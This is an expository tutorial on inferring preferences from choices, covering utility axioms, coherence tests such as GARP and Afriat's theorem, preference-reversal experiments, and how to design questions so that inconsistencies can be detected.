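# Inferring Preferences from Choices: Data Collection, Coherence Checks and Parameter Estimation

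## Why answers, coherence and numbers are handled separately

Preference inference means working out what a person values from their choices. Economists infer preferences from purchases, decision analysts from interviews about trade-offs, and developers of AI systems from people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. The decision maker is the person whose preferences are being inferred, and the analyst collects the choices and draws the inference. Mousseau (2005), in *A general framework for constructive learning preference elicitation*, has in mind an adviser and a client who build a model of the client's preferences together, but the decision maker can also be a shopper who never meets the analyst.

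The analyst first collects choices, then checks whether any stable preference could have produced them. The last stage is to estimate the numbers that describe that preference, such as how many days of holiday make up for a lower salary or how much risk a person will accept for a larger prize. The analyst can skip the check because fitting software accepts contradictory answers as well as consistent ones.

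### Preferences, utility functions and axioms

A preference relation ranks options by recording, for each pair, which option the decision maker prefers or that they are indifferent between them. Mousseau notes that a European school of decision aiding adds incomparability, for pairs on which the person can state neither a preference nor indifference. A questionnaire that forces a choice on every pair doesn't record which pairs are incomparable.

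A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option always gets a higher number. It represents the ranking compactly, since ten options need only ten numbers but make 45 pairs. For some sets of choices, no utility function fits. The conditions that choices must meet to have one are called axioms. The basic axioms are completeness (the decision maker can compare every pair) and transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

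A representation theorem shows that if choices meet certain axioms, a utility function of a certain kind can represent them. For a finite list of options, the axioms are completeness and transitivity, and the proof assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, then A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. When A is preferred to B, transitivity ensures that A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A gets the higher number. Conversely, any preferences that a utility function represents must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. Infinite sets of options require a further condition, usually some form of continuity.

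Theorems of this kind also establish how much information the numbers carry. If 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking, so do 100, 2 and −5, or any other three numbers in the same order. Utility of this sort is ordinal, or unique up to a strictly increasing transformation. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, makes the same point about choices without uncertainty, where any monotonic transformation of the value function works equally well. An analyst with only ordinal data therefore cannot report that someone likes A twice as much as B.

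Choices between gambles support stronger conclusions. The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern covers such choices, and Abbas presents its axioms as five rules. The decision maker can list each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. They can rank the outcomes transitively. Given a better, a middle and a worse outcome, they can name a probability at which a gamble between the better and the worse is as good as having the middle one for certain. They will accept that gamble in place of the middle outcome, or the middle outcome in place of the gamble, wherever either occurs. Of two gambles over the same two outcomes, they choose the one with the higher chance of the better outcome.

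Suppose the possible outcomes are a permanent post, a one-year contract and no job. The decision maker is indifferent between the contract for certain and a 60% chance of the post with a 40% chance of no job. On a scale from 0 (no job) to 1 (the post), the contract has a utility of 0.6. An application that offers a 50% chance of the post, a 20% chance of the contract and a 30% chance of no job has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, so the decision maker should slightly prefer it to the contract for certain.

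Multiplying all the utilities by 200 and adding 10 does not change that conclusion, but taking their square roots does. The three outcomes keep their order, but the contract rises to about 0.77 and the application to only about 0.65, so the recommendation reverses. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. The analyst can report that the contract lies 60% of the way from no job to the post, which would be meaningless for ordinal utility.

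The stages have this logical order because these theorems are conditional. A parameter such as the weight on salary relative to holiday describes the rate at which a person would trade one for the other. If no preference relation underlies the choices, that rate does not exist, and the estimate reflects the fitting procedure and the list of questions.

### The smallest contradiction

If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, their choices form a cycle. A utility function that represented these choices would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

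If the analyst fits scores anyway, the counting recipe gives each option a score of 2, since each is at least as good as itself and one other. A more common method is least squares, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) develops for ranking problems. In its simplest form, the analyst records each choice as a difference of 1 and looks for scores whose differences are as close as possible to the recorded ones. The three fitted differences, x = s(A) − s(B), y = s(B) − s(C) and z = s(C) − s(A), add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. The sum of squared errors, (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + (z − 1)², therefore simplifies to x² + y² + z² + 3. This is smallest when all three differences are zero, so the options get equal scores, as they would for someone indifferent between all three.

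| Answers | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Indifferent on all three pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| The cycle, with "A over B" given twice | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 3.6 |

The last row is more troubling than the first. The analyst has asked one of the three questions twice and received the same answer both times. This repetition alone makes the method, which previously treated the options alike, rank A first, C second and B last. That ranking contradicts two of the person's three distinct choices (B over C, and C over A).

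A cycle is also easy to overlook when there are other options. If we add an option D that the person rejects in favour of each of the others, least squares gives A, B and C a score of 0.25 each and D a score of −0.75. This ranking looks sensible because D does belong at the bottom, but a person who rejects D and is indifferent among the other three gets the same four scores.

The Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference of their scores, gives the same tie. An analyst usually fits it by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable. For the three-answer cycle, those scores are equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance for every choice. For the coherent answers in the third row, no finite scores maximize the likelihood, because moving A's score further up and C's further down always improves the fit. An analyst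 who treated convergence as a sign of good data would therefore misjudge both cases.

### Reasons for checking before fitting

Getting scores from a model is not evidence that the scores mean anything. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce the choice probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. Suppose a person chooses A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. Each pair has log-odds of ln 3, so the model requires log-odds of ln 9 for A over C, which is a 90% chance. If the person instead chooses C over A 75% of the time, no scores will reproduce the data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* also observes that practitioners fit the model whether or not the condition holds. Other models have a similar problem. According to *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons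 data* (2024), standard approaches to comparison data impose transitivity, although experimenters have reported cyclic preferences since the 1960s.

Reporting the error along with the scores is better than reporting only the scores, but an analyst can't tell from the size of the error alone whether it comes from incoherent choices or from an unsuitable model. Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking needs a "certificate of reliability", which they base on the part of the data that the scores leave unexplained. In the four-option example, that part is half of the total variation. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021), which applies the method to people's reports about members of their community, uses a cycle ratio that is zero when the scores explain everything. The third row of the table, however, has an error of 0.33 even though those answers contain no contradiction. The error comes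 from recording each choice as a difference of exactly 1, which no three scores can satisfy for all three pairs.

A coherence test that assumes no functional form avoids this ambiguity, and its result holds whichever model the analyst fits afterwards. Abbas uses the example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, where the best amount of peanut butter depends on the amount of jelly. Suppose someone ranks four sandwiches from best to worst: thick layers of both, thin layers of both, thick peanut butter with thin jelly, and thin peanut butter with thick jelly. This ranking is transitive, but an additive utility function, which adds a value for peanut butter to a value for jelly, cannot represent it, because more jelly improves the sandwich when the peanut butter is thick and spoils it when the peanut butter is thin. An analyst who tested coherence by fitting the additive form would mistake the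 model's poor fit for a contradiction in the person's preferences.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, raised the same objection to standard practice in economics. Economists chose a formula for utility, estimated its parameters and then tested whether the estimates met the restrictions that utility maximisation implies. Varian thought it especially unlikely that consumers maximise an arbitrary parametric approximation, and pointed out that analysts can check the underlying inequalities directly. Blundell (2017), in *Consumer Behaviour & Revealed Preference*, quotes Daniel McFadden's complaint that parametric models "interpose an untidy veil" between data analysis and economic theory.

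Timing also matters, because the analyst can ask the decision maker about a contradiction while the interview is still open, but not once all that remains is a file of scores. In the three-answer cycle, reversing any one answer removes the contradiction, but reversing "C over A" puts A on top, reversing "A over B" puts B on top, and reversing "B over C" puts C on top. The analyst can't tell from the choices alone which answer to reverse. The decision maker may be able to explain that they misread a question or thought of a criterion only at the last pair, or may decide after reflection to change nothing. Mousseau recommends telling the decision maker about inconsistencies and offering several ways to resolve them, and adds that the statements need not be errors and that the process can continue with the inconsistency in place.

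### Origins in economics and decision analysis

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that consumer better off. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, traces the subject from there through Houthakker in 1950, Afriat in 1967 and Diewert in 1973 to Varian in 1982. The early theory took a consumer's entire demand function as given, which no analyst ever observes. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, worked from a finite list of purchases instead. This discussion paper was published in a journal in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state his theorem that such data are consistent with maximising a continuous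 and increasing utility function exactly when they contain no revealed preference cycle with a strict preference in it. Economists call this condition GARP. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, then showed how to test data for consistency, recover the preferences and forecast demand without assuming any formula for utility.

Decision analysts, who could question the person directly, developed a similar habit. The standard reference is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which Abbas cites for its utility independence conditions. Salary is utility independent of holiday if a person's preferences among gambles over salary stay the same at every level of holiday. The analyst can then assess salary without repeating every question at each level of holiday. This shortcut gives wrong numbers if the condition fails, so the analyst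 has to ask about the condition before asking for values. This check is narrower than Afriat's because it assumes that a utility function exists and tests only its form.

### The case against separation

Many psychologists and decision analysts doubt that people have finished preferences for the middle stage to find. Mousseau contrasts a descriptivist view, on which preferences exist before the questioning and the analyst tries to match them, with a constructivist view, on which people form many of their preferences when someone asks. On the constructivist view, "true" parameter values need not exist, and a clash between an early answer and a late one may show only that the person has learned something in between. In Mousseau's own procedure, the analyst infers parameters from a few statements and shows the decision maker the resulting ranking, the decision maker objects to part of it, and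 the analyst infers again. These points are a serious objection to running the stages once in a fixed order, but a weaker objection to keeping them distinct, because the analyst still has to check in every round whether any parameter values reproduce all the statements.

Other critics accept that preferences exist but object to exact tests. People misread questions and press the wrong button, and a single slip among fifty answers can create a cycle. Varian defended tests that assume no functional form, but conceded that the exact versions "do not allow for an 'error term'", so the data either pass or fail. A statistician may prefer to model error, and even cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), for example, estimates a cyclic component alongside the scores. How well this works depends on the data. An analyst cannot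 distinguish a slip from a settled cyclic preference using three answers given once each, whatever the model, so anyone who wants to make that distinction has to plan for it when choosing the questions.

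## Collecting choices that can later be checked

To tell an occasional mistake from a stable preference cycle, an analyst has to collect more answers than are needed to rank the options. The form of the questions also matters, because people often rank the same options differently when choosing between them than when pricing them.

### The main question formats

In a pairwise choice, the decision maker picks one of two options. The task is easy to explain, but each answer gives only the order of one pair. To learn by asking how strong the preferences are, the analyst would need questions such as whether moving from B to A is a bigger improvement than moving from D to C. Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* that ten options could require up to 4,950 such questions. They propose timing the pairwise choices instead,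 assuming that people decide faster when the preference is stronger. The assumption fails whenever an answer is slow because the question was hard to read.

One choice from a budget line gives the analyst many pairwise comparisons. Suppose a person has 12 tokens to spend on apples at 1 token each and loaves at 2 tokens each. If they take 2 apples and 5 loaves, they have turned down 8 apples and 2 loaves, along with everything else that 12 tokens would buy. To use these comparisons, the analyst has to assume that the person wants more of both goods and has looked at the whole line.

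In other formats, the decision maker gives a number. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) compares the main ones. For a certainty equivalent, the analyst fixes a gamble and the decision maker names the sure outcome that is equally good. If €80 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of €200 and otherwise nothing, expected utility theory gives €80 a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (€200). For a probability equivalent, the analyst fixes the sure outcome and the decision maker names the probability that makes the gamble equally good. The 60% chance of a permanent post in the earlier job example is one such answer. Both methods turn stated probabilities directly into utilities, so the utilities are wrong if the decision maker gives small probabilities too much weight or large ones too little.

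Trade-off questions avoid this problem by comparing two gambles. In Wakker and Deneffe's medical version, a patient has one of two diseases and must choose an operation before anyone knows which. The common operation gives 5 more years of life with disease 1 and 6 with disease 2. The new operation gives 2 years with disease 1 and Y years with disease 2. The decision maker names the Y that makes the operations equally good, which we can call x₁. The analyst then replaces the 6 with x₁ and asks again, which gives x₂. If p is the probability of disease 2, expected utility theory implies

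p[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − p)[u(5) − u(2)] = p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The p on the left cancels against the p on the right, so x₁ lies exactly halfway in utility between 6 and x₂. Neither the analyst nor the patient needs to know p. The result also holds if the person distorts probabilities, as long as they give the diseases the same weights in every question. The drawbacks are that two gambles are harder to compare than a gamble and a sure thing, and that each question includes the answer to the previous one.

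Analysts often obtain such numbers from a price list, a column of pairwise choices in which one amount rises from row to row. The row where the person switches from one option to the other marks the equivalent, although a person who switches several times has no single equivalent.

Records of behaviour outside the laboratory, such as supermarket purchases or job changes, capture choices with real stakes and take up none of the decision maker's time. However, the analyst sees what the person chose but often not what else they considered. One loyalty card may also record purchases for a whole household. Nobody faces the same decision twice under the same conditions, so an analyst can't easily tell whether a change in purchases comes from a mistake or from a change in circumstances, such as a new baby.

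### Paying people for their answers

A careless answer to a hypothetical question has no consequences for the decision maker. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, cites two studies in which real incentives made people's choices less random. He adds that utility measurements often remain hypothetical because utility functions curve noticeably only over gains or losses too large for real payments in a laboratory. Wakker and Deneffe's questions about years of life also had to be hypothetical.

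When the stakes are small enough, researchers usually pay out one question, selected at random after the session. If they paid for every question, people could treat their answers as a portfolio, for example by taking a risk on one question because they had already secured money on another. With random selection among 40 questions, the expected utility of the session is the average of the utilities of the 40 chosen options. Each answer affects only its own term in that average, so the best answer to one question doesn't depend on the others. This argument assumes either that people's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern substitution axiom or that they consider each question in isolation. Random selection also lowers the stakes, since a mistake that would cost €2 if its question were selected costs 5 cents on average.

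The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism gives people a reason to state an honest price. The decision maker owns a bet and names the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the decision maker sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, they keep the bet and play it. The stated price determines whether a sale happens but not how much the seller receives. If someone values a bet at €4, asking for €5 would make them miss an offer of €4.50, and asking for €3 would make them sell at an offer of €3.50.

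Sellers do best by stating the bet's true value to them only if they understand the procedure and obey the substitution rule, since the random offer turns the whole task into a larger gamble. The incentive to be truthful is also weak. Suppose offers are spread evenly between €0 and €10, and a seller asks €5 for a bet worth €4 to them. An offer falls between the two prices one time in ten, and the average loss is then 50 cents, so asking too much costs the seller only 5 cents on average. Experimenters who use the mechanism may therefore need long instructions and practice rounds.

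### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether people rank bets the same way when choosing between them as when pricing them. The two bets in each pair had nearly equal expected values. One was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced every bet separately. If both answers come from the same utilities, the bet a person chooses should also get the higher selling price.

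| Experiment | People analysed | Price requested | Payment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| II | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| III | 14 | Selling | Real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, people chose the safe bet about half the time but gave it the higher price in only 12% of pairs. Of the 173 participants, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences as strongly when they reversed them as when they did not, so they weren't close to indifferent. The third experiment used a roulette wheel, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and individual coaching, and 11 of the 14 participants still made such reversals.

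Carelessness cannot explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each person has one true preference within each pair of bets but sometimes misreports it, at one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, the observed shares in the three experiments imply values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 for p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. Individual answers could also be very stable. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, one student had chosen the safe bet all three times, yet he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

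They argue that when people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little for the chance of losing. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this account. The larger the long shot's possible loss compared with the safe bet's, the more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the possible winnings correlated with pricing the long shot higher (0.55) but hardly at all with choices. The reversals in that experiment are weaker evidence against utility theory, however, because someone who pays for a bet with their own money can sometimes reverse without being inconsistent.

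Economists were suspicious of the psychologists' work on preference reversal, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) describe their experiments as an attempt to discredit it as applied to economics. The attempt failed, and according to Collins and James (2015), reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes in method. Grether and Plott even reported more reversals with real payments than without, although later work on random choice has cast doubt on the measure used for that comparison. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

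Collins and James point out that these studies usually compare pairwise choices with prices from the selling version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Both the format and the payment rule therefore change, and a person who violates the substitution rule might reverse because of the mechanism. An analyst can separate these possibilities by testing the contradiction in a single format. The student's answers imply that he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to 450 points for certain, and 450 points to the safe bet. If he confirmed all three preferences in direct pairwise choices, his preferences would be cyclic. If he chose the 450 points over the long shot, the contradiction would be between his choices and his prices, and neither set of answers would be incoherent on its own.

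### Certainty equivalents and probability equivalents

People can give inconsistent answers to two question formats even when both require a number about the same gamble. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people for either a certainty equivalent or a probability equivalent, then used the answer to construct a later question asking for the other. Someone who says that a 50% chance of €200 is worth €80 should answer 50% when later asked what chance of €200 is worth €80. This test doesn't depend on expected utility theory, because a person who distorts probabilities in a stable way should pass it too. Across four experiments, with gains and losses, probability equivalents gave systematically higher utilities than certainty equivalents.

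Wakker and Deneffe's results show how large the gap can be. They used trade-off questions to find outcomes with utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for each person. They then asked for certainty equivalents, which should have had the same utilities, and for probability equivalents of the trade-off outcomes, which should have been 25%, 50% and 75%. The table gives the averages. In the experiment on years of life, 41 people answered the trade-off and certainty-equivalent questions, and 20 gave probability equivalents. In the experiment on money, 35 people gave probability equivalents.

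| Utility | Years of life, from trade-offs | Years of life, from certainty equivalents | Probability stated, years of life | Probability stated, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 69.8% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 87.5% | 79.3% |

The difference between the two utilities in the first row would change medical advice. On average, the scale in the experiment ran from 6 years of life to 31.5. Suppose a patient with these average answers can have 11.3 years for certain, or an operation with a 40% chance of 31.5 years and a 60% chance of 6. The operation has a utility of 0.4. With the probability equivalents, the sure option has a utility of 0.535, so the doctor should advise against operating. With the trade-off answers, the sure option has a utility of only 0.25, so the doctor should advise the operation.

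Wakker and Deneffe suggest two causes: people overvalue certainty, which affects both kinds of equivalent, and they pay more attention to whatever the question asks them to adjust, so a question about probabilities makes the risk more prominent. Their design can't fully separate the effects of question format and order. The later questions used the earlier answers, so everyone answered the trade-off questions first and the probability questions last. Hershey and Schoemaker ran their test in both orders, which makes fatigue or practice a less likely explanation of the gap in general.

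### Why checking needs redundant questions

An analyst who wants only a ranking of ten options doesn't need to ask about all 45 pairs. Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Twenty-one answers can distinguish at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 of them and 22 answers up to 4,194,304, so any sorting method needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. An efficient sort comes close to this by skipping questions whose answers follow from earlier answers by transitivity.

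For the same reason, such a sort can never expose a cycle. The sort skips any question whose answer is implied by earlier answers, and the last question needed to complete a cycle is always one of these. If someone has chosen A over B and B over C, the sort records A over C without asking, so the person never gets the chance to choose C. The 45 pairs form 120 triples, each of which could contain a cycle, but the sort gives every person a transitive ranking.

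Jansen and colleagues' adaptive procedure cannot detect intransitive preferences. After each answer, the program adds every preference that transitivity implies and picks the next question from the remaining pairs, so no answer can contradict earlier ones. They prove that the procedure recovers the decision maker's true preferences if and only if those preferences are transitive and the response times behave as they assume. An analyst who uses it therefore has to establish transitivity in some other way. The program also calculates response times for the skipped pairs from the times it has measured, so the calculated times provide no check on those pairs either.

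Adaptive questioning also makes early slips hard to correct. Suppose an analyst has ranked nine options and wants to insert a tenth, which the person likes best. The first question compares it with the fifth option, and the person presses the wrong button. The remaining questions compare it only with options below the fifth. It beats the seventh and then the sixth, so it ends up sixth out of ten, and none of the answers contradict this ranking. Asking about a few of the skipped pairs after the sort, such as the new option against the top one, would expose the mistake.

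The same reasoning applies to budgets. The person who had 12 tokens bought 2 apples and 5 loaves at prices of 1 and 2. If the analyst raises the budget to 20 tokens and keeps the prices, no choice on the new budget line can contradict the first one, because the person could not have afforded any bundle on that line before. If the analyst instead keeps the budget at 12 tokens and swaps the prices, the two budget lines cross at 4 apples and 4 loaves. A person who now buys 5 apples and 2 loaves contradicts their first choice, because each bundle would have cost only 9 tokens when they bought the other. Household records often resemble the first case, because rising incomes push later budget lines outside earlier ones.

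### Chained questions

When each question contains the previous answer, an early error affects all later questions. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) criticise the conventional methods because they chain answers in this way, which can even magnify a bias. They propose comparing gambles with other gambles, without chaining the answers.

In the medical trade-off question, one early mistake can distort several utility estimates. Suppose a person values every extra year equally and believes disease 1 to be twice as likely as disease 2. Six extra years under disease 2 then make up for losing three years under disease 1, so the correct answers are 12, 18, 24 and 30. If the person says 14 by mistake the first time and answers correctly from then on, the sequence becomes 14, 20, 26 and 32. The analyst assigns 14 years a utility of 0.25 when its true value on this scale is 0.31,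 and also sets the utilities of 20 and 26 years too low. The answers still look coherent because some utility function fits any rising sequence.

Wakker and Deneffe's remedy is to measure the same steps again with different outcomes under disease 1. In this example, the person would say that 14 years under disease 2 and none under disease 1 is as good as 6 years under disease 2 and 4 under disease 1. The same 4 years should then make up for the step from 14 to 20, but the person will ask for 22 instead of 20. The analyst then knows that the answers conflict, but not which one is wrong.

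Blavatskyy shows that random errors make the middle of the utility scale the least reliable when the analyst fixes the first outcome's utility at 0 and the last one's at 1. The variance of the utility after i of n steps is then proportional to i(1 − i/n), so with four steps the three outcomes in between have relative variances of 0.75, 1 and 0.75. He contrasts this with Wakker and Deneffe's conjecture that later answers suffer more, but the two are compatible. The accumulated error does grow with every answer, but setting the last utility to 1 hides it at that end. Errors don't accumulate with probability equivalents, because each error affects only one utility, but that method has the bias described above. For long sequences, Blavatskyy recommends using trade-off questions only to find a probability that the person weights as one half, and then asking for certainty equivalents with that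 probability.

### A design checklist

An analyst can build the following into a study before collecting any answers.

- Repeat some questions, far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer, and swap the positions of the options. Repetition gives an estimate of how often people slip. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked about each pair three times in their third experiment, but reminded participants of their earlier answers before the last round, which is good for careful answers and bad for estimating error rates.
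- Ask about all three pairs in some triples, and choose the triples in advance. If the analyst asks about B and C only after A has beaten both, neither answer can create a cycle. Triples are enough when the study covers every pair and allows no ties, because any longer cycle then contains a shorter one. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, the choice between A and C completes a cycle of three whichever way it goes.
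- Make budget lines cross, preferably near the bundles that people are likely to buy. Lines that cross only at the extremes give the test little power to detect incoherence.
- Connect all the options through comparisons. If people compare five jobs with one another and five holidays with one another, but never a job with a holiday, the analyst can add 100 to every holiday's score without changing the fit. Nine comparisons are enough to connect ten options, but they leave nothing to check.
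- Randomise the order of the questions separately for each person. Oliveira and Dias, in *The potential learning effect of a MCDA approach on consumer preferences*, list reasons why answers change during a survey: people get used to the task, discover what they want, tire, or stay anchored to the first question. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they review found learning effects. Randomising doesn't stop people from learning, but it prevents the analyst from mistaking the effect of a question's position for a preference. Where one question needs the answer to another, the analyst can at least vary the order of the blocks.
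- Hold some questions out of the estimation and use them to test the fitted model's predictions. The analyst should pick them before seeing the answers, and include pairs that the other answers already settle if transitivity holds.
- Keep an identifier for each respondent with every answer, as Wakker and Deneffe do in their published data. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two votes to one. Without identifiers, the analyst would find a cycle that none of the three people has.

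## Testing whether choices are coherent

An analyst can diagram one person's choices by drawing each option as a point, with an arrow from each chosen option to the options the person turned down for it. The choices are incoherent if the arrows form a loop, unless the person could be indifferent among all the options in it. A pairwise choice adds one arrow, while a purchase from a budget adds arrows to all the other options the person could have afforded at those prices.

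Suppose a shopper spends €10 a week on apples and loaves. In week 1, apples cost €2 and loaves €1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, written (4, 2). In week 2, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys (2, 4). Each bundle costs €10 when bought but would have cost only €8 in the other week. One arrow therefore runs from (4, 2) to (2, 4), and another runs back.

### Three axioms

A bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost the same or less. The preference is strict if the other cost less. In week 1, the shopper could have taken (2, 4) and spent the remaining €2 on two more loaves to get (2, 6). Anyone who wants more bread prefers (2, 6) to (2, 4), and the shopper chose (4, 2) over (2, 6), so the shopper must strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). If (4, 2) and (2, 4) had cost the same, the shopper might have been indifferent between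 them. The first bundle in a chain of direct comparisons is indirectly revealed preferred to the last.

Dziewulski and colleagues point out that unless we assume the shopper wants more of both goods, any purchases could be explained by indifference among all bundles.

The shopper's choices violate three axioms of revealed preference. Under Samuelson's weak axiom (WARP), a person who directly reveals a preference for one bundle over a different one must never directly reveal the opposite preference. Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) extends this rule to chains of any length. The generalized axiom (GARP) forbids chains that return to their starting bundle, but only if at least one step is strict.

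SARP and GARP differ when people are indifferent between bundles. Suppose both goods cost €1 and another shopper with €6 buys (4, 2) one week and (2, 4) the next. Each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so WARP and SARP fail. GARP holds because the two bundles cost the same and the shopper may like them equally. SARP suits an analyst willing to assume that every budget has a single best bundle.

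WARP and GARP differ when a cycle involves three or more purchases. Suppose that each week a person has €2 and buys one item.

| Week | Apple | Loaf | Cheese | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2 | €1 | €3 | Apple |
| 2 | €3 | €2 | €1 | Loaf |
| 3 | €1 | €3 | €2 | Cheese |

The person reveals a strict preference for the apple over the loaf, the loaf over the cheese, and the cheese over the apple. These preferences form a cycle, so GARP fails. WARP still holds because no two weeks contradict each other: the apple was too expensive in week 2, the loaf in week 3 and the cheese in week 1. This can't happen with only two goods. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* (Engle-Warnick and Mishagina, 2016) explains that, with two goods, comparing purchases two at a time is enough to test GARP.

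### Afriat's theorem

A person who maximises utility satisfies GARP, because utility cannot fall along a chain of revealed preferences and return to its starting value. Afriat's theorem establishes the converse, that some utility function explains any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP. This function can always be concave, which roughly means that extra goods add less and less utility. An analyst can therefore never reject concavity with a finite list of purchases at fixed prices.

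The proof goes through a set of inequalities. For each purchase t, with prices pₜ and bundle xₜ, we look for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of bundle xₜ, and λₜ is the value of an extra euro at time t. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how many more euros xₛ would have cost than xₜ. Because additional spending has diminishing returns, the utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most λₜ times this amount.

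In each week, the shopper's chosen bundle cost €2 more than the other bundle would have, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now suppose that the shopper had bought (6, 2) in week 2 instead. That bundle would have cost €14 in week 1, so the first inequality becomes u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁, while the second stays the same. The values u₁ = 0, u₂ = 3 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. Afriat's construction then takes the lower of the two ceilings as the utility of any bundle of a apples and l loaves:

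U(a, l) = min{2a + l − 10, a + 2l − 7}.

This gives (4, 2) a utility of 0 and (6, 2) a utility of 3. Everything affordable in week 1 satisfies 2a + l ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 0. Everything affordable in week 2 satisfies a + 2l ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 3. Each purchase therefore has the highest utility the shopper could afford that week.

Other numbers also satisfy the inequalities, so an analyst shouldn't treat this function as a measurement of the shopper's preferences. The first solution gives (4, 8) a utility of 6 and (8, 2) a utility of 5. If we choose u₂ = 4 and λ₂ = 2 instead, (4, 8) still gets 6 but (8, 2) gets 8, which reverses the ranking, and the two purchases don't show which ranking is right.

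### The test as an algorithm

The analyst can test GARP without solving the inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) describe a simpler four-step procedure, due to Varian, in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*.

1. Calculate what every purchased bundle would have cost at each set of prices. Enter the results in a matrix with a row for each set of prices and a column for each bundle. The shopper's rows are (10, 8) and (8, 10), and the diagonal shows actual spending.
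2. Compare each entry with the diagonal entry in its row. If it is no larger, draw an arrow from the bundle bought at those prices to the bundle in that column. If it is smaller, mark the arrow as strict.
3. Add the indirect arrows, a step known as finding the transitive closure. Warshall's algorithm takes each bundle in turn as a stepping stone. Whenever arrows lead from i to the stepping stone and from there to j, it adds an arrow from i to j.
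4. Look for a pair in which a direct or indirect arrow leads from i to j and a strict direct arrow leads from j back to i. The choices satisfy GARP if and only if there is no such pair.

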